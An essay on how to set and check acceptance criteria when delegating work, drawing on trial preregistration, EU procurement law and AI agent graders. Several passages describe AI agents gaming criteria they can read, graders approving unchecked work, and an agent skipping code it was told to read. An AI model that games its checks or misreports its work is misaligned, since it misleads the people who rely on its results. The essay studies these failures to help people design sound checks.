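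The Oxford team wrote to the journal about each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none, although all five journals endorse the guidelines that require papers to declare changes to their outcomes. Editors at the *New England Journal* replied that they use their own judgment about which outcomes to report. *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that switching outcomes is acceptable if the main results stay the same. The editors may sometimes have been right about the science, since the team didn't assess whether any switch had produced a wrong conclusion. But a reader who sees only the paper can't tell whether a switch was harmless or was made to get a better result. The team also added two outcomes to its own study near the end, and disclosed this in the paper.

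Public registration therefore did little to stop undeclared changes when nobody compared the paper with the plan as part of their job. A museum director who files the four points and never looks at them again can likewise depart from them unnoticed. Having a trustee check the memo against a copy of the list would do more to hold the director to it than making the list stricter.

### Fixing a poor standard

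*Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (Szollosi et al., 2020) rejects both the strong argument for preregistration, that it solves statistical problems such as the false positives from many tests, and the weak one, that it nudges researchers to think harder about their theories and methods. Szollosi and colleagues argue that a test tells researchers something only to the extent that the statistical model matches the theory behind it, and that fixing the test in advance doesn't improve a poor match. They also see little reason to expect that filling in a form will help anyone think of a better theory.

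This applies fairly directly to delegation. A director who decides in advance that the memo must cite fifteen sources could apply that rule faithfully and still accept a useless memo.

In lecture slides on preregistration, Lakens (2025) replies that the critics contradict one another. Szollosi and colleagues hold that statistical problems become irrelevant when theory dictates which comparisons to make, while others object for the opposite reason. Lakens also quotes a colleague who calls most of the criticisms "half-baked" and says they have already been answered. Neither point answers the objection, because one of the critics could still be right even if they disagree with each other. Surveyed researchers name better planning as a main benefit of preregistering. This slightly supports the weak argument, but the researchers are reporting on their own thinking.

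An earlier, more modest claim by Nosek and colleagues holds up better against the objection. They argue that preregistration shows readers which parts of a study the researchers had planned, which is useful even when the theory is weak. Likewise, committing to one of ten mediocre standards prevents a director from later picking whichever one a bad draft meets. To improve the standard itself, the director needs criticism of the list before the work starts, like the criticism reviewers give a registered report.

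### When the work can be rerun at once

Preregistration prevents researchers from searching through their results because they commit before any results exist. A heart trial takes years, so nobody can secretly run it twenty times and register the version that worked, but a researcher can do roughly that with AI models in an afternoon.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how widely the results of such a search can vary. Many researchers now run psychological experiments on AI models instead of people. Vaccaro tested whether models are prone to anchoring, the tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has just seen. The test had 2,430 versions, combining nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. On a scale where 0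 means no anchoring, people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. Scores across the versions ranged from below 0, where the estimate moves away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could report that models anchor as people do, don't anchor at all, or do the reverse, and could support any of these conclusions with results from several models.

Horton and colleagues, economists whom Vaccaro quotes, instead take the low cost as a reason to question the benefit of preregistering. If an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, anyone who doubts the result can run it again. Vaccaro answers that a rerun reproduces only the version in the paper and doesn't show how many others the researcher tried first.

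That answer is sound, but the usual form of preregistration doesn't reveal the earlier attempts either. A researcher can run all 2,430 versions, pick one and register it as if it were untried. In the template, Vaccaro therefore asks for the exact model version, the full text of every prompt and the history of pilot tests, including how many prompts and models the researcher tried and whether the results shaped the hypothesis. Researchers who plan to test several models must name and report all of them. Vaccaro accepts that a dishonest researcher can lie on the form, but expects that a dated record and shared raw data will make lying riskier.

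Thomas and colleagues' protocol relies less on honesty. A researcher finalizes the procedure using current models and registers it with a rule for which future models qualify. The researcher then runs the deciding analysis on the first qualifying model to be released. Since that model doesn't exist when the procedure is registered, nobody can have already tried the procedure on it.

They tested the idea on two questions with known answers. One was what share of 100 peer reviews from 2020 an AI had written, which they took to be none because the reviews predated the public release of such tools. The other was how often the second of two daily food diaries contained fewer calories, which was about half the time. They put both questions to 20 models in 11 ways, varying the wording, the settings and whether the items came singly or in batches. Small changes could produce a false finding. Claude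 Sonnet 4.6 labelled none of the reviews as AI-written when given them one at a time with a plain prompt, but 13% when given them in batches of ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the next model released, labelled none in those batches.

Across all models, 23 combinations of model and method gave a false finding about the reviews, and 17 of these (74%) failed on the next model. For the diaries, 32 of 44 (73%) failed. Thomas and colleagues then preregistered their own test, and the first qualifying model came out six days later. Of the seven methods that had produced a false finding on the previous model, six failed on the new one. Real effects that the researchers built into the diary data showed up on the next model about as often as in a retest of the same model. A researcher who registered on a random day in the study period would have waited a median of about ten days for a qualifying model.

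The figure for the diaries partly reflects a lenient threshold. Thomas and colleagues counted a false finding whenever a model chose the second day at least 53% of the time, and someone who tosses a fair coin 100 times gets 53 or more heads about 31% of the time. About a quarter of all valid diary results met the threshold, and 27% of those picked for meeting it did so again on the next model. A method chosen for its result therefore did about as well as any other method would have. The protocol removed the advantage of choosing, but many false findings still met the threshold.

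Even with fixed criteria, a delegator can still search for a draft that passes, because an agent can rewrite a memo in minutes. Suppose again that a worthless draft meets the director's only criterion 20% of the time. If the director asks for ten independent drafts and all are worthless, the chance that at least one passes is 89%, the same as for choosing among ten standards afterwards. Using several criteria helps a great deal if they are independent. A worthless draft meets four such criteria only 0.16% of the time, and ten drafts raise that to about 1.6%. The director can also limit the number of drafts beforehand, or at least tell the trustees how many came before the one they are reading. If the director watched the agent try the task before writing the list, the trustees should know that as well, for the same reason that Vaccaro asks for the pilot history.

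### An agent can read the criteria

Preregistration works by binding the person who judges, and a list of acceptance criteria binds a delegator in the same way. But in a drug trial, the effects being measured don't depend on what the researchers chose to count. If patients on the drug have fewer heart attacks, as the trial plan predicted, the result is informative partly for that reason. An agent, however, is given the criteria and asked to meet them, so it can tailor its work to them. When the work meets the criteria, the delegator learns that the agent can follow the list, but learns less about the qualities the list was meant to stand for.

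The museum's first point, for example, requires the memo to give the strongest reason against its own recommendation. If an agent included one without being asked, the director could take it as a sign that the whole memo was carefully thought through. An agent that has read the requirement may include a reason only because it has to, and may pick one that is easy to answer. The director could avoid this by giving the list to a trustee instead of the agent. The list then couldn't influence the memo, much as a scientist's preregistered predictions don't influence nature. But the agent would have to guess what the trustees wanted.

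## What do public tenders show about criteria that bidders can read?

A public buyer must publish the criteria it will use to choose among bids. When a town wants a housing survey or a new school, for example, firms can read its criteria as they write their offers. According to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Public Procurement Act*, public authorities in the EU spend about €2.6 trillion a year on public procurement, or 15% of GDP. Losing bidders have a reason to sue, so courts have had to decide in some detail what a buyer must fix before bids arrive and what it can leave until later.

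### What a buyer has to announce

The main EU rule is Article 67 of Directive 2014/24/EU, which requires public buyers to choose the "most economically advantageous tender". They can identify it from cost alone or from a combination of price and quality. Quality can include technical merit, accessibility and appearance, so assessing a bid can take as much judgment as assessing the museum memo.

A buyer that judges bids on more than price must publish the relative weight of each criterion. It can give a range instead of a single figure, and if it has objective reasons for not weighting the criteria, it can list them in order of importance. The criteria must relate to the purchase and must not give the buyer "an unrestricted freedom of choice". They must also come with specifications that let the buyer verify what bidders claim.

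One reason to publish criteria and weights before bidding is equal treatment. A firm that can afford either a larger team or a faster timetable needs to know which the buyer values more. A local firm may have heard this at the town hall, but a foreign firm has only the published list. The other reason is to prevent favouritism, because a buyer who sets the weights after reading the bids can often find weights that make a preferred firm win.

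### Weights chosen after the bids arrive

In the leading case, *Lianakis & Ors* (2008), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on a tender from the Greek town of Alexandroupolis. The town wanted a land register and a plan for an area with fewer than 2,000 inhabitants. Its notice listed three criteria in order of priority: experience, staff and equipment, and ability to finish on time. The award committee gave these criteria weights of 60%, 20% and 20% and decided how to score each one only after thirteen consultancies had responded. It scored experience by the value of completed projects and gave no points for projects worth up to €500,000, although the budget for this contract was €461,737.

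The winner scored 78 points and the next two firms 72 and 70. The two losing firms complained that the winner had won because of rules the committee made up afterwards. The court held that a buyer can't apply weights or sub-criteria that it hasn't shown to bidders beforehand. It didn't ask whether the committee had favoured anyone.

When a tender ranks its criteria without giving their weights, a committee that has seen the bids may be able to pick the winner by choosing the weights. Suppose one firm earns full marks on the first criterion and 40% on the other two, while a second firm earns 60% on the first and 90% on the others. With weights of 60, 20 and 20, the first firm wins by 76 to 72. With weights of 40, 35 and 25, which keep the same order, the second firm wins by 78 to 64.

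In an earlier case, *ATI EAC* (2005), the Court of Justice had allowed a buyer to set weights later. According to isurv's summary, the buyer had published its criteria and five headings under the third one. It decided how much each heading would count after the bids came in, shortly before opening the envelopes. The court accepts this only if the decision does not change the published criteria, contains nothing that could have affected how firms prepared their bids, and is not based on anything likely to discriminate against one of them.

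The second condition is hard to meet, because a firm that knew one heading was worth four times as much as another would presumably have written more about it. Read strictly, the condition permits only weights that a bidder would have ignored, and a buyer seems to have little need for those.

### The weight on paper and the weight in practice

Buyers have more freedom over how they turn a bid into a score. In *TNS Dimarso* (Court of Justice, 2016), the Flemish Region had advertised a housing survey worth about €1.4 million, with 50 points for quality and 50 for price. The committee graded each of the four bids as high, satisfactory or low on quality, and then looked at the prices. Three firms received "high", and the cheapest of them won at €913,570. Dimarso, one of the other two, objected that the call for bids had not mentioned this scale.

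The court held that a buyer doesn't have to publish its evaluation method, because a committee needs some leeway in organising its work. In principle, the buyer must fix the method before it opens the bids, unless it can show why that was impossible. The method must not change the published criteria or their weights.

The Flemish method probably failed that last test, though the court left the final decision to the Belgian judges. The method had only three grades for quality, so it ignored any difference in quality among the three "high" bids, and price decided between them. The fourth bid was about €71,000 cheaper than the winner but came last because its quality was "low", so price apparently didn't count between bids with different grades. A bidder who saw "50/100" beside each criterion would not expect either result.

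Not everyone agrees that buyers should be allowed to leave the method unpublished. The EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, had earlier ruled on a tender in which the buyer multiplied a mark for efficiency by a mark for effectiveness without publishing that calculation. The court held that the calculation was only a consequence of the evaluation and not a criterion. Sanchez-Graells, in *How precisely must evaluation rules be described in procurement documents*, calls this finding highly controversial and thinks it may conflict with *Lianakis*. The objection has force because the choice of calculation can decide who wins.

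### A ranking nobody chose

Suppose a buyer gives up to 50 points for quality and works out the points for price as

50 × (lowest price among the bids) / (this bid's price).

The cheapest bid earns all 50 points and a bid at twice that price earns 25. The buyer publishes the formula before any bids arrive and never changes it. Bids A and B come in first, and then a third firm submits C, which has a very low price and very poor quality.

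| Bid | Price | Quality points | Total with only A and B | Total with A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 30 | 80 | 55 |
| B | 125 | 39 | 79 | 59 |
| C | 50 | 4 | – | 54 |

C loses, but its bid changes the winner from A to B, even though nothing about A or B has changed and the buyer's opinion of each is the same.

This happens because the formula scores each price against the lowest price, L, and C's bid lowers L. A's lead over B on price is 50 × L × (1/100 − 1/125), or 0.1 × L. When A is the cheapest bid, L is 100 and A leads by 10 points on price, just enough to beat B's lead of 9 on quality. When L falls to 50, A's lead on price falls to 5. Any third bid below 90 puts B ahead of A, so B could exploit the formula by persuading a friendly firm to submit a cheap bid that has no chance of winning.

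The Belgian judges in the *Dimarso* case mentioned another formula, which gives full marks to the lowest price, zero to the highest, and scores the prices in between proportionally. Applied to the same three bids, it gives A about 47 points, B 39 and C 54, so C, the hopeless bid, wins.

The buyer can avoid the reversal by stating what a quality point is worth in money. If a point is worth 2 units, B's nine extra points are worth 18, which is less than the extra 25 it charges, so A beats B whoever else bids. A narrowly beats C too, because C is 50 cheaper but its quality is worth 52 less. The buyer could also use a gate, rejecting any bid with fewer than 10 quality points before working out the lowest price, so that C could not affect the result.

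A buyer can catch such reversals by testing the scoring formula on invented bids before publishing it. A delegator who asks several agents for a memo risks the same reversals if each draft's score depends on how it compares with the best one.

### How bidders exploit a formula

Bidders can also tailor their bids to the scoring formula. *Information and Competition in U.S. Forest Service Timber Auctions* (Athey and Levin, 2001) covers sales in which the Forest Service published an estimate of how much timber of each species stood on a tract. Firms offered a price per unit for each species. The Forest Service multiplied these prices by its own estimates and sold to the highest total, but the winner later paid for the timber it actually cut.

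Suppose the Forest Service estimates 600 units of fir and 400 of pine, and a firm that inspects the tract finds 500 of each. If the firm offers $50 a unit for both, its bid counts as $50,000 and it pays $50,000. If it offers $80 for fir and $5 for pine, its bid still counts as $50,000, but it pays only $42,500. Athey and Levin found that firms did skew their bids towards species that the Forest Service had overestimated. Rivals who had noticed the same error could afford to raise their total bids, so competition returned much of the potential gain to the seller.

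Construction firms do something similar when a highway department pays them by the quantity of each material. In *Scaling Auctions as Insurance* (2023), Bolotnyy and Vasserman examined bridge maintenance in Massachusetts and found bids consistent with this skewing, which builders call unbalanced bidding. The firms also seemed to dislike risk, since they bid less on items whose final quantities were uncertain.

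A single fixed price for the whole job would leave bidders nothing to skew, but the contractor would charge for bearing the risk that the work needs more concrete than anyone expected. Bolotnyy and Vasserman estimated that the formula that firms could skew still saved the state a substantial amount compared with fixed prices. Evidence that people game a criterion is therefore not enough to justify dropping it, because the alternative may be worse.

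### When the buyer cannot describe the work

All these rules assume that the buyer can describe what it wants. Private buyers don't have to follow them. *Auctions versus Negotiations in Procurement* (Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis, 2009) found that private buyers in Northern California chose a building contractor by negotiation nearly half the time between 1995 and 2000. They were more likely to negotiate when the project was complex.

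One explanation is that competitive bidding discourages builders from sharing what they know. A builder who spots a mistake in the plans can keep quiet, bid low and charge for the correction later, whereas a builder in negotiation can point it out while the design can still change. The study's evidence that bidding suits complex work poorly is indirect, because it records which method buyers chose and doesn't compare the same building under both. But these buyers were spending their own money, so they presumably tried not to waste it.

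Later corrections can be expensive even when the work looks routine. In *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2014) estimated that adapting California highway paving contracts after the award cost 7.5–14% of the winning bid. Firms expect disputes and disruption when plans change, and they include the cost in their bids.

Public buyers have less freedom to negotiate because of the risk of favouritism. In *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance*, Coviello, Guglielmo and Spagnolo (2018) tested whether some extra freedom does harm. In Italy, public works above a certain value had to go to an open auction, while buyers could more easily choose which firms to invite for works below it. The researchers compared works just below and just above the threshold, which should otherwise be much alike. With more discretion, the same firm was more likely to win repeatedly,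 but the outcomes they could measure were no worse and perhaps better.

A firm may win contracts repeatedly because the buyer has learned to trust its work, or because it has ties to local politicians. *Discretion and Supplier Selection in Public Procurement* (2021), by Baltrunaite and colleagues, gives some reason to suspect political ties. The study covers Italian municipal works from 2009 to 2013, when a reform gave officials more discretion. After the reform, politically connected firms won a larger share of contracts, and the winning firms were less productive. Both effects were concentrated among the weaker procurement agencies.

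*Rules, Discretion, and Corruption in Procurement* (Decarolis, Fisman and colleagues, 2020) used confidential data on corruption investigations. It found that discretionary procedures were associated with corruption only when the buyer had invited fewer firms than the rules required or had scored bids on more than price. The second finding is a problem for buyers who want to consider quality, because the judgment needed to recognise a better bid also gives a dishonest official a way to conceal corruption.

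The Italian results can be reconciled more easily because the studies measured different outcomes. Coviello and colleagues measured how the work turned out on average, while the others examined who won and whether police were investigating. Discretion could improve results in competent agencies while inviting abuse in weak ones. The Italian threshold gave buyers freedom over whom to invite, so the study by Coviello and colleagues offers little evidence about letting buyers change the criteria after reading the bids.

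### Reforms since 2025

Recent reforms give buyers more freedom in how they buy but still require them to announce how they will judge bids. The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation on public contracts and concessions*, published in September 2026, would replace three directives. According to the Commission, buyers could negotiate in every procedure. They would normally have to give quality at least 30% of the weight, or 50% for labour-intensive work, but could still decide on price alone if specifications or contract conditions were enough to secure quality. Those specifications would then serve as pass/fail requirements.

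A draft released before the final proposal, together with the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, shows how a buyer could negotiate while keeping its criteria fixed. The buyer publishes the criteria and weights at the start and says which features of the work are not open to negotiation. It can then hold several rounds of talks, with revised bids after each, but can't accept changes to the final bids. The draft also calls for criteria that are "specific, objective and measurable". It lists aesthetic qualities among the things a buyer can score but doesn't indicate how to measure them.

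A minimum weight for quality may also achieve less than it appears to. If a committee gives every bid 27 points out of 30 for quality, price decides the contract whatever the official weight, much as it did among the three "high" bids in Flanders. In the Fair Trade Advocacy Office's *NGOs, trade unions, social economy organisations and progressive businesses welcome progress* (2026), a coalition of campaign groups and trade unions raises the concern that environmental aims, working conditions, innovation and the preference for European suppliers would compete for the same share of the score. Since 30% is a minimum, a buyer could enlarge that share, but only by giving price less weight.

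Large contracts usually include quality criteria already, so the minimum will probably matter mainly for smaller purchases, according to Clifford Chance's *EU Public Procurement Reform* (2026). The rule may still change, since the European Parliament's *Public Procurement Act* (2026) gives the end of 2027 as the target for concluding negotiations. The regulation would apply only two years after it enters into force, according to Loyens & Loeff's *From three Directives to one Regulation*.

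The UK has replaced its version of the EU rules with the *Procurement Act 2023*, which took effect in February 2025. The Act requires buyers to describe how they will assess bids against the criteria and to say whether failing any of them would disqualify a bid. That goes further than *Dimarso*, which let buyers withhold their method. The Act also drops "economically" from "most economically advantageous tender". Ward Hadaway's *Procurement in a Nutshell* explains that this change makes it clearer that the lowest price doesn't have to win. Government training material, *Module 7 assessment and award of contracts*, tells buyers that criteria must be "sufficiently clear, measurable and specific", though "sufficiently" is one of the vague words INCOSE warns against.

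In the United States, federal statutes require buyers to state their evaluation factors and the relative importance of each. Under the long-standing procurement regulation, much as under *Dimarso*, buyers did not have to disclose their rating method. The government began rewriting that regulation in 2025, but a new regulation can't remove a statutory duty.

### One agent instead of many bidders

The museum director owes an agent none of this. The agent has no rivals who are entitled to equal treatment, and it doesn't lose a month's work if the director changes the weights. The director can tell it the new weights and ask for another draft. The director could also withhold some criteria from the agent, while a public buyer has to show bidders everything that will count. Only the protection against favouritism still applies, and here it protects the trustees.

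The second condition from *ATI EAC* is useful even when the agent has no rivals, because it separates harmless clarifications from changes that call for a new draft. If the director decides after reading the memo that sources should appear in footnotes, the agent would have written much the same memo had it known. But the agent would probably have done different research had it known that the effect on local people would count twice as much as income, so the director would learn little about how well it followed its instructions by rejecting the memo on that ground.

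Like a bidder, an agent reads the weights and can focus on the criteria worth the most points. It may also know things that the director doesn't, and that kind of knowledge made skewed bidding possible. An agent that has looked at twenty museums and presents three has an advantage similar to that of the timber firm that has inspected the tract. Asking for the full list, with a reason for each exclusion, would reduce that advantage.

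A director who isn't sure what to ask for can borrow from negotiation and let the agent comment on the criteria before fixing them. The *Procurement Act 2023* lets public buyers consult suppliers while designing award criteria, before publishing the tender notice. An agent might point out that the museum has no record of how much free visitors donate, so requiring every number to come from the records or a named source would push it towards an estimate. It might also suggest criteria it can easily meet, as any supplier would, so the director should still decide which suggestions to adopt.

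## How are criteria given to AI agents, and what do they change?

After settling the four points, the museum director can show them to the agent before it writes, give them to a grader who checks the draft, or do both. An agent that has read the criteria may write a better first draft, and one that learns which criteria its draft missed may revise it better. The trustees may also find the finished memo easier to review, even if it is no better. Companies that sell agents tend to treat these effects as one, but the evidence for them differs considerably.

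### A grader with its own copy of the rubric

In May 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, opened a feature called "outcomes" to developers who run agents on its service. *Define outcomes*, Anthropic's guide to the feature, explains that the developer supplies a description of the result and a rubric, and the agent starts work at once. When the agent finishes a draft, the service starts another AI model as a grader. The grader has its own context window, which is the text a model can use as it works. It can inspect the draft but can't see the reasoning that led to it. It scores the draft on each criterion separately and explains which ones the draft met. If the draft falls short, the service passes the explanation to the agent, which revises the draft for another check.

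The loop runs for up to three rounds by default, and the developer can set the limit as high as 20. It can end when the draft satisfies the rubric, the agent runs out of rounds, or the developer interrupts it. It can also end in failure if the rubric doesn't fit the work, for instance because it contradicts the description. An agent that runs out of rounds still leaves its files behind, so a delegator has to check how the loop ended before relying on them.

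Nowicki and Bhat (2026), in *Outcomes*, a guide for Anthropic's customers, try this on a one-page brief about the economics of fast charging for electric cars in the United States. The description listed seven topics, including demand charges (fees based on a customer's peak power use) and the finances of a named charging company. The rubric was more specific. It required the brief to quantify demand charges, in dollars per kilowatt or as a share of operating cost, and to give the company's net profit or loss, citing its most recent annual or quarterly report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission rather than a press release or news article. The grader had to open every cited page, find the quoted words and judge whether they supported the claim.

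The first draft met the standard on five of the seven topics. It called demand charges the "single largest operational wildcard" without giving a figure, and it took the losses of EVgo, a charging company, from a news site. The agent added a figure of $20 per kilowatt and replaced the news article with a document from the SEC's website that listed EVgo's 2024 loss as $126.7 million. The grader rejected that document too, which was an earnings press release EVgo had filed with the SEC as an exhibit. The agent then found the annual report, and the grader approved the brief on the third check. The whole process took just under 13 minutes.

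A hurried human checker might have accepted anything on the SEC's website, so the second rejection is impressive. But the approved brief seems to break the rubric in two places. Its quotation for EVgo's loss is only a table heading, with no loss figure, although the rubric required the quoted passage to support the claim. The rubric also called for the company's most recent report. The run took place in May 2026, and American listed companies report every quarter, so the report for 2024 was almost certainly out of date. The service starts a new grader for each check, and none of the three flagged the date.

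In this example the agent read only the description and learned the rubric's requirements from its failures. The example therefore shows criteria improving a revision, but provides no evidence about first drafts. Nowicki and Bhat say that a developer can also put the rubric in the agent's instructions, which helps the agent work toward the requirements, but that an agent left to check its own work won't reopen a page it has already cited.

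### Graders that approve everything

Nowicki and Bhat warn that, by default, a grader approves whatever it receives. If the rubric only requires checking that the brief covers demand charges, the grader can confirm that a paragraph on the subject exists without opening any sources. Most first drafts pass this way, so the agent never revises them. Nowicki and Bhat recommend wording each criterion so that the grader has to produce evidence, such as the figure itself or a page it has opened.

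They also advise developers to describe what counts as proof instead of prescribing a command, because a check that depends on a missing command never runs. The rubric should rule out shortcuts the agent might take, such as replacing a dead link with a copy from another site. It should also specify the feedback format and list what the grader should ignore, so that the grader doesn't keep returning work over minor style points. A developer who has no rubric can show Claude a good example of the work, ask what makes it good and turn the answer into criteria.

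The museum's third point would need rewriting under this advice, because a grader can confirm at a glance that a memo names three similar places. The grader would have to check more if the point required it to open each museum's website, confirm the entry price and quote the memo's reason for choosing that museum.

Nowicki and Bhat see little harm in strictness, since a grader that is too strict adds an extra round while a lenient one lets a bad version through. That probably understates the harm. OpenAI's audits of coding tests found over-strict checks that rejected correct work, and extra rounds would not fix that. In the charging example, a source counts as dead if it is behind a paywall or blocks automated visitors, so the agent would have to drop even the best study on the subject if the grader couldn't open it.

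The advice is also hard to follow. *Define outcomes* warns against vague criteria, but its own sample rubric for a financial model asks for growth assumptions that are "explicitly stated and reasonable". A grader can see whether the agent stated the assumptions, but must still judge whether they are reasonable, which is the sort of question the rubric was supposed to settle.

Giving a grader work that should fail can show whether it checks anything. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026) tested a grader for software changes this way. Changes that developers had accepted scored 98 out of 100 on average. Submitting no change, an unrelated edit or a fix for a different problem earned nothing. Code with the expected names but nothing inside them earned partial credit on three points and full credit on none. The director could run a similar test with a memo that has all the right headings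 but no argument.

A delegator can also look for weaknesses in the criteria before the run. Trail of Bits' *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) describes asking OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to draft a goal, list the shortcuts a model could take to satisfy it, and tighten the criteria to rule them out. The firm had also noticed that Codex tended to skip parts of a program even when told to read all of it, so it built a tool that records which lines Codex has opened instead of relying on Codex's own report.

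### What the companies offer and claim

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that success rates were "up to 10 points" higher for agents using outcomes than for agents in an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. The 10-point figure is the best case, not the average. In internal tests, success rose by 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint files. The announcement doesn't give the number of tasks or the definition of success. If the company measured success with something close to the rubric, part of the gain only confirms that agents fix what a grader tells them to fix. The figures also cover the rubric, the grader and the extra rounds together, so they can't show how much the written criteria contributed.

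One customer, Every, uses the feature to filter drafts. Its writing service scores each draft against the company's editorial principles and the user's own voice, and returns only those that pass. As with the director who asks for ten memos, a draft can pass by chance if the service produces enough of them.

OpenAI made a comparable "goal mode" for Codex generally available on 21 May 2026, according to gihyo.jp (2026). OpenAI's *Prompting* explains that the text of the goal is both the starting instruction and the criteria for completion, so the agent can read all the criteria. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* recommends goal mode for long jobs, such as moving a program to a new system, that have a "verifiable stopping condition", which most judgment-heavy work lacks.

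Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar command. After each turn, a small model reads the conversation and decides whether the user's condition is met, not yet met or impossible. It can't open files or run anything, so Anthropic advises users to choose conditions that the agent's own output can demonstrate. A test result that appears in the conversation meets that requirement. For the museum memo, the small model would have the agent's claim that it checked three entry prices, but couldn't check them itself. OpenHands, an open-source agent, also relies on a judge model. If its software can't read the judge's verdict, it treats the work as unfinished and continues, which is safer than wrongly treating the work as finished, as long as someone has capped the number of rounds.

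### One engineer's experiments with design

In March 2026 Anthropic published an engineer's account of getting Claude to design websites and build whole applications. The account is not a controlled study, and many of its judgments depend on the engineer's own taste. It is still useful because good design is much harder to test than a spreadsheet.

For websites, the engineer wrote four criteria and gave them to both the agent that made the designs and the agent that evaluated them:

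- Design quality: the site feels like a coherent whole with its own mood.
- Originality: someone has made deliberate choices instead of using templates.
- Craft: the spacing, colours and type are technically sound.
- Functionality: people can find what they need without guessing.

The engineer gave the first two more weight because Claude already did well on the others. The evaluator browsed each live page, scored it and wrote a critique, over 5 to 15 rounds that could take four hours. The first versions, made before any critique, were already noticeably better than designs made with no guidance at all. This suggests that reading the criteria helped, but a paragraph of ordinary design advice might have helped as much.

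The phrase "the best designs are museum quality" also pulled the designs towards one particular look, which the engineer hadn't expected. The agent seems to have treated the phrase as a style to follow, though the engineer presumably meant it as a standard.

Scores generally rose over the rounds and then levelled off, but the engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. Progress could also be abrupt. The agent's page for a fictional Dutch art museum was polished but predictable by the ninth round. In the tenth, the agent discarded it and built a three-dimensional gallery with doorways between the rooms, which the engineer admired. A delegator who wants a design would therefore benefit from keeping every version and comparing them at the end.

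For applications, a planning agent expanded a short request into a full specification. Before each stage, the building agent proposed what it would make and how to verify it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal until the two agreed on what "done" meant. When the agents built a program for making retro video games, one stage had 27 criteria for the level editor alone. The evaluator also scored each stage on broader qualities such as visual design, and the stage failed if any score fell below the minimum.

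The resulting game was playable, whereas the characters in a single agent's version didn't respond to the controls. But the multi-agent setup cost over 20 times as much and started from a plan with 16 features, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of agreeing on criteria. Nobody represented the user in the negotiations, so if the planner had misunderstood the request, the two agents could have agreed on 27 precise criteria for the wrong program.

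The evaluator was unreliable at first. It found real faults, then reasoned that they were minor and approved the work. The engineer read its logs for verdicts that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions. It took several rounds of this before the grading was reasonable, and some bugs still got through.

When a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, became available, the engineer dropped the separate stages and left the evaluation until the end. The evaluator became unnecessary for tasks that the new model handled well alone, but it remained useful on harder ones. In a music program, it found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and, a round later, that the record button didn't record anything.

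### Do criteria improve the first draft?

A controlled experiment gives better evidence that the content of a specification matters. In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) asked 72 people with some training in requirements to write a short program with ChatGPT-4o. One of the two tasks was to suggest free times for a meeting. A third could start immediately. Another third first filled in a template with the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria and constraints. The rest first filled in a longer template, which also asked for rules that must always hold, things the program must never do, unusual cases, and how to choose between equally valid answers.

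The researchers then ran 33 hidden tests on each program. Programs written without a specification failed 21.5 tests on average, compared with 19.7 for the short template (8.7% fewer) and 11.4 for the long one (47.2% fewer). The differences between the groups were statistically significant in a simple comparison. In a second analysis that allowed for the task, the long template still roughly halved the expected failures, but the result was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Current models are also much stronger than ChatGPT-4o and probably guess more of the unstated rules correctly.

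Programs did worse when their specifications included acceptance criteria. Onagh and Nayebi suspect that harder specifications included them more often. A simpler explanation is that the long template, as printed, has no field for acceptance criteria, so the specifications that include them come mostly from people who used the short one. The finding is therefore little reason to avoid acceptance criteria, but it does suggest that adding the heading doesn't help unless the text under it settles something the model would otherwise have to guess.

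Schmalbach's delegation experiment fits this reading. It used ten small software tasks, such as correcting a rule that rejected email addresses containing a plus sign. In some runs, the agent received the kind of request a competent colleague would write. In others, it received equivalent task information as an explicit contract, which also listed the files it could change and the evidence it had to return. All 64 runs passed the hidden checks and none changed files outside the permitted set, so the contract had no failures to prevent. Tasks this easy can't show whether a contract would help with work that agents often get wrong.

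Some harder tasks have detailed criteria, but their designers usually hide them from the agent. *sudo L7* (2026), a test of senior engineering work, has 60 tasks, each graded on its own list of criteria, for a total of 1,287. Of these, 374 are gates, and an attempt fails if it misses any gate on its task's list. Just over half of the gates concern something other than whether the code works, such as whether the agent reported its work truthfully. *DeliverBench* (2026), which covers professional projects with several stages, also hides its grading materials from the agent. Both measure how well an agent works out for itself what a good result requires. Researchers could learn what written criteria add by rerunning the tasks with the criteria visible to the agent.

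### Do criteria improve revision?

The evidence on revision is stronger. In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 34 models 1,000 problems in law, the humanities, mathematics and other fields, each with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no items. The models could revise their answers over five turns. The table shows the share of two models' answers that met every item.

| What the model received | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
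|---|---|---|
| First answer, before any revision | 29.5% | 4.7% |
| Only a request to revise | 31.3% | 4.6% |
| The whole checklist | 75.8% | 48.2% |
| The items its last answer had missed | 94.7% | 69.7% |

Asking the models to improve their work without further guidance achieved almost nothing. Showing them the checklist helped a lot, and telling them which items they had missed, as a separate grader would, helped more. When the models saw only half of the items, they fixed those and still struggled with the rest.

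These gains come partly from information in the checklist items. Lee and colleagues had to write most of the checklists from reference answers, so an unmet item can give the model part of the answer. If the director tells the agent that the memo should mention lost donations, the next draft will mention them and be better for it, but the idea will have come from the director.

Revision can also damage work that was already good. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents that write long research reports. Each report was graded against a rubric, and the agent then received realistic feedback about a single unmet criterion. The agents made over 90% of the requested changes. But across content and format requests, revision weakened or removed 16–28% of the material already covered, and four of the five agents covered less of the rubric afterward. Requests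 to change only the format also led to losses. Better prompts and a separate agent for revisions didn't solve the problem, although newer models may handle it better.

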